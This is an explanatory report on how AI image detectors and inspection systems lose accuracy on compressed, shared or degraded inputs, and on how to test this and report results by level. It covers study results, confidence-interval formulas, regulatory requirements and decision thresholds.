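Real and generated images can differ in compression even when every file has the same format. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors on 2,000 JPEG files of faces, half of them real, and only later looked at how the files were encoded. In the 250 files per class that they checked, all the real faces had one table of step sizes and all the generated faces had another. The step sizes added up to 1,483 for the real faces and 375 for the generated ones, so the real faces were much more heavily compressed. A program could have sorted these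 files by their headers alone.

The best single detector had a ranking score of 0.996 on the faces and 0.456 on a second set of 80 screenshots, where 0.5 is chance. It may have failed on the screenshots because they show other subjects and come from other generators, or because it relied on a difference in compression between the two classes of faces that the screenshots don't have. Singh and colleagues say that to test which explanation is right, they would have to encode both classes of faces the same way and score them again, which they have not done.

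### Which errors become more common

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) collected 12,095 receipts, tables, posters, charts and screenshots, about half of them real and half generated by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. NPR, by far the best of five detectors, caught 81% of the generated images and passed 97% of the real ones. After JPEG compression at quality 65, it caught almost none of the generated images in any of the six categories. If it still passed the real images, its accuracy would be about 50%, the same as guessing. Nearly all of its errors would be false negatives, so a person relying on it would conclude that almost every image was genuine.

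Wang and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that NPR depends on fine detail. But strong blur also removes fine detail, and it hardly changed the results. A detector that treats JPEG traces as a sign of a real photograph would behave this way. The collection also had the usual difference in formats, with all the generated images stored as PNG and some of the real ones as JPEG, so the good results on clean files may be partly due to format.

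*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy by JPEG quality for 14 detectors, all trained on images from one recent generator, Qwen-Image, and tested on images from seven generators. These are five of the 14, including the study's own detector, FPD.

| Detector | Clean | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPD | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 88.7% |
| LTD | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 78.3% |
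| B-Free | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.4% | 85.1% |
| DDA | 84.0% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 57.1% |
| ForgeLens | 76.5% | 83.7% | 70.3% | 54.9% |

LTD lost 15 points at quality 50, but a tester who stopped at quality 75 would think that compression didn't matter for it. ForgeLens gained 7 points from light compression. As in the audit by Zhou and Wang, such a gain is a reason to check the file formats before trusting the result.

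The study doesn't divide these errors into false positives and false negatives, but one of its results differs sharply from TextRich's. In the GPT-Image-2 test at quality 50, the retrained NPR was 89% accurate. Half of the pictures were real, so it must have detected at least 78% of the generated ones. In TextRich, the publicly released NPR detected almost none from the same generator, under milder compression. The difference may come from the training on recent images, or from one test using documents and the other mostly ordinary pictures. Either way, NPR's design doesn't always fail under JPEG compression.

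### Pictures that passed through social platforms

Platforms typically convert a picture's format, shrink it if it is too large and apply enhancement filters before compressing it as a JPEG, according to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025).

In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to Facebook, X and Telegram, then downloaded them. The visible damage was slight. Facebook degraded the images most, with a typical error of about 4 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. They then tested six detectors trained only on images that had not been uploaded. The table shows how five of them performed on real faces and on faces generated by StyleGAN2.

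| Detector | Generated faces caught, before upload | After Facebook | Real faces passed, before upload | After Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| P2G | 93% | 2% | 99% | 100% |
| R50-E2P | 99% | 66% | 96% | 74% |
| CLIP-D | 94% | 80% | 95% | 79% |
| MISLNet | 100% | 72% | 99% | 41% |

Which error grows depends on the detector. NPR and P2G classified almost every image as real, while MISLNet labeled most of the real faces as generated. Li and colleagues suggest that errors like MISLNet's may occur because the faint edges between JPEG's blocks of pixels can resemble the traces a generator leaves.

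The JPEG quality factor alone would not have predicted these results. X used a quality factor of 87 and Telegram used 85, but NPR detected 62% of the Stable Diffusion XL images after X and only 32% after Telegram. This is probably because Telegram shrank the images from 1,024 pixels to 800, while X did not resize them. X also serves as a control for smaller images, because it doesn't alter those of up to 768 by 768 pixels. NPR detected 43% of the 512-pixel images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 both before and after X, but 8% after Facebook.

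Dell'Anna and colleagues did not run the detectors on software-compressed copies of the same images, so their study can't show how well results on such copies would predict the results they measured. DailyBench's figures allow a rough comparison, because the same 14 trained detectors were tested on both compressed images and eight sets of images collected online. The rank correlation with average accuracy on the online images works out at 0.70 for accuracy at quality 50 and 0.76 for accuracy on clean images, so the compressed test was no better than the clean one at predicting which detectors would do well online. For the three sets taken from Facebook, Reddit and X, the correlations are lower, at 0.33 for the compressed test and 0.59 for the clean one. Both of these figures are very imprecise, because there are only 14 detectors and many of them performed close to chance on these sets.

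The software test also badly overestimated the accuracy of some detectors. Effort's accuracy fell from 85.7% at quality 50 to 58.1% on the online images, and B-Free's fell from 85.1% to 54.5%. FPD's fell only from 88.7% to 85.0%. The online images also come from different generators and show different subjects, so compression is not the only cause of these drops. The separate causes hardly matter to users, who encounter all of these differences at once.

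### Training on compressed images

Compression made almost no difference when *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on photographs that AI had partly repainted. The best detector's ranking score fell only from 0.68 on uncompressed images to 0.66 at JPEG quality 60. But 0.68 was not far above chance, so compression could not have lowered the score much.

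Their results are more convincing on photographs that Stable Diffusion 2 had regenerated completely, where the same detector's score fell only from 0.96 to 0.93 at quality 60. An earlier study had found that the PatchCraft detector fell from 0.98 to 0.60 on these images. Pandolfini and colleagues credit their training, in which they compressed the images several times. That is plausible, but their detectors differ from PatchCraft in many other ways.

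Results in TrueFake suggest that training on artificially degraded images helps but is not enough. CLIP-D, which held up best overall, was trained on compressed images, while P2G was not. But MISLNet and R50-E2P were also trained with compression, blur and rescaling, and both still performed much worse on images shared on Facebook.

Comparing the same detector before and after such training gives cleaner evidence. *Bridging the Gap* (Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues, 2025) did this with four detectors of manipulated faces in videos. After training on original videos, the detectors missed many of the fakes that had passed through Facebook or YouTube. Further training on videos that had actually been through the platform recovered much of the lost performance.

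Montibeller and colleagues found that training detectors on software imitations of uploaded videos worked about as well in most cases as training on real uploads. They made the imitations by uploading a few videos, downloading them and noting the new resolution. They then used software to compress each original increasingly strongly until the file was no larger than the platform's version, and applied the average setting to all the other videos. The estimated setting became stable with about 30 videos per resolution, and results were less consistent when upload limits left them with fewer. They did not test detectors on the imitations, so it is still unproven that accuracy on imitated uploads matches accuracy on real ones.

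Training on the same damage as the test also makes the test less informative. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that training on altered images raised ImageNet-C scores most when the alterations resembled the damage in the test, and that several methods did worse on new kinds of damage that looked different. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on a single kind of noise were an extreme case. If a detector is trained and tested on JPEG files, a good score shows that it can handle JPEG, but it may still fail on a screenshot or a photograph of a screen.

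### Checks that a tester can run

Before running any model, a tester can check whether a simple program can sort the files into their classes using only their format, dimensions, file size and JPEG quantization tables. If it does better than chance, the collection needs repair. The best repair is to start from uncompressed originals in every class and process them all the same way. If the real photographs exist only as JPEG files, the tester can first compress the generated images with the same quantization tables, then process both classes identically. Comparing the model's scores before and after the repair shows how much it relied on the format. The same problem can occur in other fields. For example, if a hospital's scans of sick patients come from one machine and those of healthy people from another, a model can learn to recognise the machine.

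Testers should then combine faults in the order they occur. Darkness, blur and noise arise in the camera, so they come before shrinking and compression, and a second round of compression simulates a forwarded message. The order matters because compression smooths away some of the noise already in the image, but not noise added afterwards. The test should also include at least one kind of damage that the model was not trained on.

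Finally, each level needs a check against real inputs. For platforms this is fairly easy, because the tester can upload the clean test set and download it again, which gives real damage on known items. For fog or dirty lenses, someone has to collect and label real examples at each level. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of inputs)

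An accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points when measured on 100 real inputs, and about 4 points on 400. If a model scores 80% on software-made "moderate" damage and 60% on 100 real inputs at the same level, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The software setting may be too mild, or the real inputs may be harder for some other reason, such as a second fault or more difficult subjects. Changing the setting until the two scores agree, as Norman and colleagues did with synthetic faces, makes sense if the setting is too mild but would hide any other cause, so the tester should first look through the real inputs that the model got wrong.

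## What should a report of results by level contain?

The main part of the report is a table of error rates by level of degradation, with the number of items behind each rate. Readers also need to know which row applies to their own inputs. Most of the work comes before anyone runs the model, and the parts inspection system illustrates the process.

### Choosing the faults and the levels

The tester starts with a random sample of, say, 400 photographs from the factory's archive and notes every fault in each one, such as dust on the lens, a dim lamp or motion blur. A ready-made list from a benchmark is a poor substitute because it includes conditions, such as snow, that don't occur in the factory. The sample may miss rare faults. A fault that affects 1 photograph in 200 has a 13% chance of not appearing among 400 (0.995⁴⁰⁰), so the tester should also ask the people who clean the lenses what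 faults they have seen and look through the system's past mistakes.

The report must define each level so that someone can recognise it in a new photograph. A software setting such as "a sigma of 3 pixels" doesn't allow this, but a program can measure the width of a blurred edge in the photograph and compare it with the narrowest crack that matters.

The table should group photographs by the level the program assigns, even if the tester knows the true level, because the program will sometimes get it wrong. Suppose a fifth of the photographs the program calls moderate are really severe. If accuracy is 85% on truly moderate photographs and 60% on severe ones, the factory will see an accuracy of 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80% on the photographs the program calls moderate.

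A level can also be too broad. If "severe" covers everything from thick haze to near darkness, an accuracy of 60% might be the average of 75% in haze and 45% in the dark. Splitting the level makes sense if the factory would treat the two conditions differently and the tester can find enough photographs of each.

### Sampling each level on purpose

A random sample can show how common each level of degradation is in the field, but it usually contains too few examples of rare levels to measure accuracy on them. If 1% of photographs are severely degraded, a random test of 1,000 contains about ten of them. If the system gets six of those ten right, its measured accuracy is 60% with a margin of error of about 30 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 30% or as high as 90%. A random sample would need about 50,000 photographs to include 500 severely degraded ones.

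Collecting a fixed number of images at each level takes much less work, and the results can be weighted afterwards by how often each level occurs in the field. But the levels can then differ in ways unrelated to degradation, such as one having too many castings from the camera with the dustiest lens. Each level should therefore include defective and sound parts from the same range of cameras and production lines.

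The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns of a similar problem in its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. For example, if every photograph of a melanoma includes a ruler, a model can learn to recognise the ruler. The FDA suggests that testing at three or more geographically diverse sites may be appropriate.

### Fixing the metrics before the test

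For the inspection system, the two main metrics are the detection rate (the share of defective parts it reports as defective) and the false-positive rate (the share of sound parts it reports as defective). The threshold stays at 0.5 in every row because the factory uses 0.5 for all photographs. If the tester picked the best threshold for each row after seeing the results, the table would describe a system the factory doesn't use. If the factory wants a different threshold for each level, the tester should choose the thresholds on one set of photographs and measure both rates on another.

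A dated plan should record these choices, the main comparisons, and the rule for excluding photographs. Without one, a tester who gets a poor result on severely degraded photographs could then exclude the worst of them as unusable.

### The finished table

The tester uses 500 photographs at each level, 250 of defective parts and 250 of sound ones.

| Level | Photographs | Detection rate | Margin of error | False-positive rate | Margin of error | Abstentions, if allowed | Field mix |
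|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 97% | ±2 points | 1% | 0.4% to 3.5% | 0% | 30% |
| Mild | 500 | 93% | ±3 points | 3% | ±2 points | 1% | 30% |
| Moderate | 500 | 80% | ±5 points | 10% | ±4 points | 8% | 25% |
| Severe | 500 | 40% | ±6 points | 20% | ±5 points | 35% | 15% |

Since half the parts are defective, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound parts that pass. At the moderate level, that is (80 + 90) ÷ 2 = 85%. At the severe level, it is 60%. The table shows that the system missed 150 of the 250 defective parts at the severe level and flagged 50 of the 250 sound ones, so most of its errors there were missed defects.

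The two rates are also more useful than accuracy in a factory where defects are rarer. If 2% of parts are defective, accuracy on severe photographs is 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 80 = 79.2%. That looks much better than 60%, but the system still misses three in five defective parts. Rarer defects alone don't change the two rates, though other differences, such as smaller defects, can.

The error rates come from a run in which the system had to answer every time. The abstentions come from a second run in which it could decline. Keeping the runs separate avoids a common confusion about which total a percentage is based on. Suppose that in the second run the system declined 175 of the 500 severe photographs and got 215 of the other 325 right. It was right on 66% of the photographs it answered but only 43% of all 500. A report that gives one of these figures without the number of abstentions is hard to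 interpret.

A note below the table should give the software version, the threshold, the dates of the photographs, the method of assigning levels and the number of photographs excluded at each level. It should also state whether the degradation was real or made with software.

### How wide the margins are

The margin of error at 95% confidence for an accuracy of 85% on 500 photographs is:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 500) = 0.031, or about 3 points

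The detection rate has a wider margin because only 250 of the photographs show a defect. Halving a margin takes four times as many photographs, and a margin of 1 point at 85% would take about 4,900.

This formula breaks down for rates close to 0% or 100%. The false-positive rate on clean photographs is 3 out of 250, or 1.2%, and the formula gives it a margin of 1.3 points, so the range would include negative rates. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of items and z = 1.96:

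interval = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For 3 errors in 250 it runs from 0.4% to 3.5%, which is the range in the table.

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If the system had made no false positives on the 250 sound parts, the highest true rate r that is still reasonably compatible with that result satisfies:

(1 − r)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1.2%

When a test produces no false positives, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. If that limit is 1.2%, a factory that makes 10,000 sound parts a day could still have 120 false alarms a day.

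All these formulas assume that the photographs are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 500 photographs show only 50 parts, ten times each. If the system misses a crack in one photograph, it will probably miss the same crack in some of the other nine. With m photographs per part and a correlation c between the results for the same part:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × c)

If c is 0.5, the 500 photographs give about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the margin of error at 85% grows from 3 points to 7. The margin also grows when all the photographs of severe dust come from a single afternoon. A report should therefore give the number of different parts, patients or speakers as well as the number of files.

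### Testing the same items at every level

A tester who degrades inputs with software can use the same items at every level, so that only the degradation changes. In a factory, the tester can also do this with real degradation by photographing the same 500 parts through a clean lens and then through a dusty one.

Using the same items can also narrow the margin on the drop. Let b be the number of items that go from right to wrong, and c the number that go from wrong to right:

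drop = (b − c) ÷ n

margin = 1.96 × √([(b + c) ÷ n − ((b − c) ÷ n)²] ÷ n)

The inspection system gets 490 of 500 clean photographs right and 425 of 500 moderately degraded ones, a drop of 13 points. If the photographs show different parts at each level, the margin of error on this drop is 3.4 points. If they show the same parts, and 66 answers go from right to wrong and 1 goes from wrong to right, the margin is 3.0 points. The smaller margin alone hardly justifies the trouble of using the same parts at each level.

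The gain is much larger when many items are difficult even without degradation. Suppose a model scores 60% on a harder test with clean photographs and 57% with mildly degraded ones. With different items at each level, the margin on the 3-point drop is 6.1 points, so the drop could easily be chance. If the items are the same, and 20 answers change from right to wrong while 5 change from wrong to right, the margin is 1.9 points and the drop is probably real. The model gets most of the difficult items wrong both times, so they no longer add noise to the comparison.

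The same reasoning applies when comparing two models at the same level. The margin narrows if the models tend to fail on the same items, and it stays the same if their failures are unrelated.

Reusing items does not reduce the margin of error on any single row, so 85% on 500 photographs still has a margin of 3 points. It also makes the size of the test easy to overstate, because four versions of 500 parts make 2,000 images but cover only 500 parts.

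### Chance findings and sparse cells

A comparison of the old and new versions of the inspection system across ten kinds of fault at four levels has 40 cells. Testers often call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large, is below 5%. If the two versions are equally good, about two of the 40 cells will show a significant difference anyway. If the cells are also independent, the probability of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

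The Benjamini-Hochberg method corrects for this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of comparisons and divides it by its place in the order. If a later adjusted value is lower than an earlier one, it replaces the earlier one. The tester keeps the differences whose adjusted values are below 0.05. If the smallest of 40 p-values is 0.01, it becomes 0.4 unless a later adjusted value is lower, and 0.4 is little evidence of a difference.

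Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, used the method when they compared how well different groups of medical trials had followed a reporting checklist. Trials of GPT-family models less often described how the AI was set up at the trial site, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.01 to 0.173, so the difference was no longer significant. A difference between off-the-shelf and customised systems remained significant, with its p-value rising from 0.001 to 0.012.

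For safety, though, dismissing a real weakness as chance can be worse than reporting a false one. If a new version does surprisingly badly in severe glare but the result is no longer statistically significant after the correction, the tester should collect more photographs with severe glare and test again, keeping the original result in the table.

Some cells will have too few items to be useful. With 9 right out of 12 photographs, accuracy is 75% with a margin of about 25 points. The tester can merge such a cell with a neighbouring one, but this easily hides the result that matters. If the tester merges 12 severe photographs at 60% accuracy with 488 moderate ones at 85%, the combined accuracy is 84.4%, and readers can learn almost nothing from it about severe photographs. Printing "9 of 12" without a percentage is more honest. If the tester does merge cells, the plan should state the rule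 in advance, such as merging any cell with fewer than 100 items into the next milder level. The merged row should show both counts.

A more sophisticated option is a statistical model that estimates all the cells together and pulls the estimates for sparse cells towards those of their neighbours. This reduces noise when neighbouring levels behave alike. But if accuracy collapses at the severe level, the model will pull that estimate up towards the moderate one and understate the collapse.

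### What each summary hides

Readers choosing between systems will want a single number. The table compares the inspection system with an invented rival on four common summaries.

| | Inspection system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the four levels | 98%, 95%, 85%, 60% | 90%, 88%, 84%, 72% |
| Plain average of the levels | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| Worst level | 60% | 72% |
| Share of clean accuracy kept at the worst level | 61% | 80% |
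| Average weighted by the factory's field mix | 88.2% | 85.2% |

The inspection system wins on both averages, and the rival wins on the other two summaries.

The plain average gives every level equal weight, as mean corruption error does for ImageNet-C, so the result depends on how the tester defines the levels. Adding a "very mild" level with an accuracy of 97% would raise the inspection system's average from 84.5% to 87.0% without any change to the system.

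The score at the worst level is a sensible summary when a failure could kill someone. But it doesn't reflect how often that level occurs, and a tester can make the score almost as low as they like by choosing a harsher level.

Reporting the share of clean accuracy that each system keeps favours systems with little accuracy to lose, as happened with MiniGPT-4. A system that only guesses keeps 100%. Subtracting the 50% expected from guessing from both accuracies helps somewhat. The inspection system then keeps (60 − 50) ÷ (98 − 50) = 21% of its advantage over guessing, and the rival keeps 55%. But a system with a clean accuracy of 52% could still score 100% if its accuracy didn't fall.

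The field-weighted average is the best single estimate of how many answers will be right, but it applies to only one site. In a dustier factory where the four levels make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of photographs, the rival would score higher, at 80.6% to the inspection system's 78.3%. The average also hides very poor performance at a level that is rare. Estimating the field mix adds uncertainty too. If each level is tested on different photographs, the inspection system's 88.2% has a margin of error of 1.2 points when the mix is known exactly, and about 1.8 points when the mix comes from a sample of 400 photographs.

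None of the four summaries separates misses from false positives, so it's better to calculate a summary for each type of error. With the factory's mix of degradation levels, the inspection system has a weighted detection rate of 83.0% and a weighted false-positive rate of 6.7%.

### Do so many numbers confuse readers?

A table with dozens of cells is harder to read than one percentage, and it gives a salesperson dozens of figures to choose from. If two systems are equally good, each will probably score higher in about half of 40 cells by luck, and each company can then advertise that its system leads in one of those conditions, such as severe glare or moderate dust.

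But a single average also depends on which inputs were selected for testing, and the reader can't see that selection. A company that tests mostly on clean photographs can report 96.7% for the inspection system without mentioning the 60%. If the whole table is published, a competitor or customer can at least check whether the advertised figure is typical.

Whether a report confuses readers depends mostly on its layout. The first page can summarize the results in one sentence, such as "The system catches 97% of defects in clean photographs and 40% in severely degraded ones, which make up 15% of this factory's photographs." The four-row table can follow, with the results for each kind of fault in an appendix or a data file. Faults that hardly change the error rates at any level can share a row. An inspector at work needs only the row for the photograph on the screen, which software can display.

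Selective quoting is harder to prevent. If the plan names the headline figures before the test, readers can see when a company has switched to more flattering ones. A buyer can also require in the contract that any accuracy figure come with its degradation level, its number of items and the result at the worst level.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest technical rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses of remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the law's text as of July 27, 2026, lists what the instructions for such a system must contain. The provider must state the level of accuracy that it tested and that users can expect, the metrics, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that level. When appropriate, the instructions must also include specifications for the input data.

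The European Commission's *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy. It also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their environment, which seems to include a dirty lens or a bad phone line. It sets no levels or test methods, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

Neither article explicitly requires results by level. But if a provider's own tests showed a detection rate of 40% in poor light, it would have a weak argument that one accuracy figure and a warning that "accuracy may be lower in poor light" were enough to comply. Article 13 also requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and a vague warning doesn't help them decide whether to trust a particular result. The US car-safety regulator was far more specific when it asked Tesla for detection distances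 by fog density.

Recital 74 in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya in *Recital 74*, urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without misunderstandings. A table with forty unexplained cells might fall short of that, but so might an average that hides a sharp drop in performance at some levels.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from July 2026, moved the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* gives the original date as August 2, 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives August 2, 2028.

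### FDA guidance on medical devices

The FDA's draft guidance comes closer to recommending results by level. It recommends that the labelling of an AI device give a confidence interval with every performance estimate and explain performance across important subgroups, including different data collection equipment. If users can choose between thresholds, which the FDA calls operating points, the labelling should give results for each, broken down by subgroup where applicable.

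The recommendations on data go further. Manufacturers should describe the equipment and conditions under which they collected the data, including anything that may affect the signal, such as whether a patient was resting or walking. They should then analyse results by subgroup for the characteristics they have identified. A manufacturer that treats image quality as one of those characteristics would produce something like the table above. But the labelling section mentions equipment and not image quality, so a manufacturer could report results by scanner model without separating sharp scans from blurred ones.

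Developers may remove incorrect or incomplete records from training data, but they should process test data only in ways that reflect real use. For example, if the finished device accepts blurred scans, the developer should not remove them from the test.

The FDA issued this draft guidance in January 2025, and even the final version will not be binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) had already asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices.

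### Checklists for medical studies

CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reports of randomised trials involving AI, has an item on poor inputs. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) explains that researchers should report how much input data was missing and how they identified and handled poor-quality data. If there was a minimum standard, they should also report what happened to patients whose data fell below it. The same applies to the comparison group, because a radiologist without AI can also misread a bad scan.

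The inspection system shows why the number of rejected inputs matters. If the factory's tester excluded every severely degraded photograph, accuracy would rise from 88.2% to 93.1%, and a reader who didn't know about the exclusions would credit the software with the improvement.

*Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* provides a companion checklist for trial plans. Under this checklist, researchers should set the minimum standard for inputs in advance and state what they will do when an input falls below it.

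Few researchers follow the item on poor inputs. Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports of medical trials of generative AI. The item applied to 72 of them, and none reported it fully. That was a strict test, since a report had to satisfy every applicable question out of a possible eight, but the average report satisfied only 5.3% of the questions that applied. The problem also predates chatbots. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) found that the typical trial covered 86% of the AI items, but that the handling of poor-quality input was among the worse-reported ones.

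Ko and colleagues argue that the item is a bad fit for most of the trials they reviewed because its drafters had images and signals in mind. In 73 of the 74 reports, the input was text that someone produced during the trial, and text has no resolution or file format to check. Their objection is reasonable, but typing errors and noisy recordings can degrade text too. Investigators could report how many messages were too garbled to understand and what the software did with them.

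*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that measure how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. Unlike CONSORT-AI, it has no item on poor-quality inputs, so a study could complete the whole checklist and still report one accuracy for good and bad scans together. Judging by *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a table of results by level would fit best under item 21, on analyses of how accuracy varies. Under that item, researchers should separate the analyses they planned from those they thought of later. Under other items, they should report the criteria for including data, the reason for the sample size and the margin of error on each estimate.

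### Model cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short standard description with each model, called a model card, that includes separate results for different groups of people, instruments and environments. One of their examples was face detection in low light. The FDA's draft guidance includes a sample model card but doesn't require one.

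AI laboratories now publish much longer documents of this kind, often called system cards, with their major models. Someone who plans to use such a model to read phone pictures of receipts should look for its accuracy on pictures of that quality and the number of pictures tested. A high score on a document-reading benchmark doesn't show this accuracy unless the benchmark reports good and bad scans separately.

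## How should a decision change with the quality of the input?

When the parts inspection system flags a clean photograph, the part is defective about two times in three. When it flags a severely degraded photograph, the part is defective about one time in 25. An inspector who doesn't know how degraded the photograph is can't tell which rate applies. The right response also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and on whether the inspector can do something better than guess, such as take another photograph.

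### What a flag means at each level

The detection rate and the false-positive rate start from parts whose condition the tester knows. An inspector has only the flag and has to work back to the condition of the part, using Bayes' rule:

chance of a defect after a flag = (share defective × detection rate) ÷ (share defective × detection rate + share sound × false-positive rate)

Suppose 2% of parts are defective at every level of degradation. Of 10,000 parts with moderately degraded photographs, 200 are defective, and the system flags 160 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 sound parts. A flagged part therefore has a 14% chance of being defective (160 ÷ 1,140).

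| Level | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Chance of a defect after a flag | Chance of a defect without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 66% | 0.06% |
| Mild | 93% | 3% | 39% | 0.15% |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | 14% | 0.45% |
| Severe | 40% | 20% | 4% | 1.5% |

Before anyone takes a photograph, the chance of a defect is 2%. A severely degraded photograph raises it to 4% or lowers it to 1.5%, so the inspector learns little from it.

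The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a flagged part is defective are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. That ratio is 97, 31, 8 and 2 for the four levels. If 2% of parts are defective, the starting odds are 1 to 49, and a flag at the moderate level makes them 8 to 49, which is 14% again. In a factory where 10% of parts are defective, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same flag makes them 8 to 9, or 47%. The starting odds can also differ between levels. If the dustiest lens is over a production line with a higher defect rate than the others, the inspector should use that line's rate.

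### When to act on a flag

Suppose the factory can only scrap a part or ship it. If p is the chance of a defect, scrapping is the cheaper choice on average when:

(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm < p × cost of a miss

This rearranges to:

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If scrapping a sound part costs $10 and shipping a cracked one costs $50, scrapping a flagged part is cheaper on average only when the chance that it is cracked exceeds 10 ÷ 60, or 1 in 6. That chance is well above 1 in 6 for parts flagged from clean and mildly degraded photographs, but just below it, at 14%, for parts flagged from moderately degraded ones. Shipping a part flagged at the moderate level costs $7.02 on average, and scrapping it costs $8.60.

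At the two worst levels of degradation, the factory would lose less money by ignoring the system than by scrapping every part it flags. Shipping all 10,000 parts uninspected costs $10,000, because 200 are defective. Scrapping the flagged parts and shipping the rest costs $1,280 with clean photographs, $3,640 with mild degradation, $11,800 with moderate and $25,600 with severe.

These conclusions depend on how bad each mistake is, which is often a guess. Moderate flags become worth acting on once a miss is a little over six times as bad as a false alarm, and severe flags at about 25 times, which is quite possible for aircraft parts. When the two mistakes harm different people, the ratio is partly a moral judgement. If arresting an innocent person is ten times as bad as failing to arrest a guilty one, the probability of guilt must be above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%, to justify an arrest. A face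 match from a poor photograph would hardly ever reach that without other evidence.

This would be simpler if the model's confidence were well calibrated at every level of degradation, because the inspector could then compare the confidence directly with the line. Most of the models in the tests described earlier are much less well calibrated than that.

### A threshold for each level

The factory can also change the threshold for degraded photographs. Suppose a higher threshold at the moderate level cuts the detection rate from 80% to 60% and the false-positive rate from 10% to 3%. Of the flagged parts, 29% are then defective, which is enough to make flags worth acting on again, and the cost per 10,000 parts falls from $11,800 to $6,940. At the severe level, there may be no threshold at which a flag is worth acting on.

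Face search may need a lower threshold for poor photographs, because blur reduces the similarity scores of the right people. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* (2026) set a threshold of 0.495 on good photographs and kept it for poor ones. At the worst quality, the search accepted only 0.6% to 1.7% of the people who were in the gallery, although every match it accepted was correct. A lower threshold would recover some of the lost matches, but it would also make innocent people more likely to be wrongly matched. The threshold should depend on how often a match with a given score is right at that level of image quality.

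### Another picture, a second source or a hand inspection

If a photograph is severely degraded, the factory's best choice is to ship the part, at an average cost of $1.00. With a clean photograph, the average cost would be about 13 cents, so a new photograph is worth up to about 87 cents if it comes out clean. If the problem is dust on the lens, a new one will be just as bad until someone cleans the lens.

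Border agencies limit the number of attempts at a photograph because travellers are queuing. If the photograph is still poor, the central system measures its quality again and can flag it, according to a presentation on eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases (Racz, 2023). The traveller should replace a flagged photograph as soon as possible, and until then only law enforcement can use it for one-to-many searches. Barring it only from these searches makes sense, because a search has many more chances of a false match than a check against one record. The exception for law enforcement is harder to defend, because a false match can do the most harm in a police search, though police may have no better picture of that person.

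A second source of evidence helps most when its errors are independent of the first source's errors. Suppose a second camera with its own lens also takes a moderately degraded photograph of a flagged part. If the system flags that photograph too, the odds of a defect become 8 × 8 to 49, and the chance rises from 14% to 57%. If the system doesn't flag it, the chance falls to 3.5%. But two photographs taken through the same dusty lens tend to produce the same mistake, so a second flag adds much less.

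The same caution applies to running several face matchers on one blurred picture. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus* found that agreement on the top-ranked person was better than a score threshold at indicating that the person pictured was in the gallery. But blur could still push several matchers towards the same lookalike. NIST suggests that a low quality score might trigger a switch to another kind of evidence. A fingerprint, for example, doesn't depend on the lighting at the gate.

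Finally, someone can examine the part itself. If this inspector never makes a mistake, the inspection saves whatever the best guess would have cost:

| Level | Best guess for a flagged part | Value of inspecting a flagged part | Value of inspecting an unflagged part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scrap | $3.36 | $0.03 |
| Mild | Scrap | $6.13 | $0.07 |
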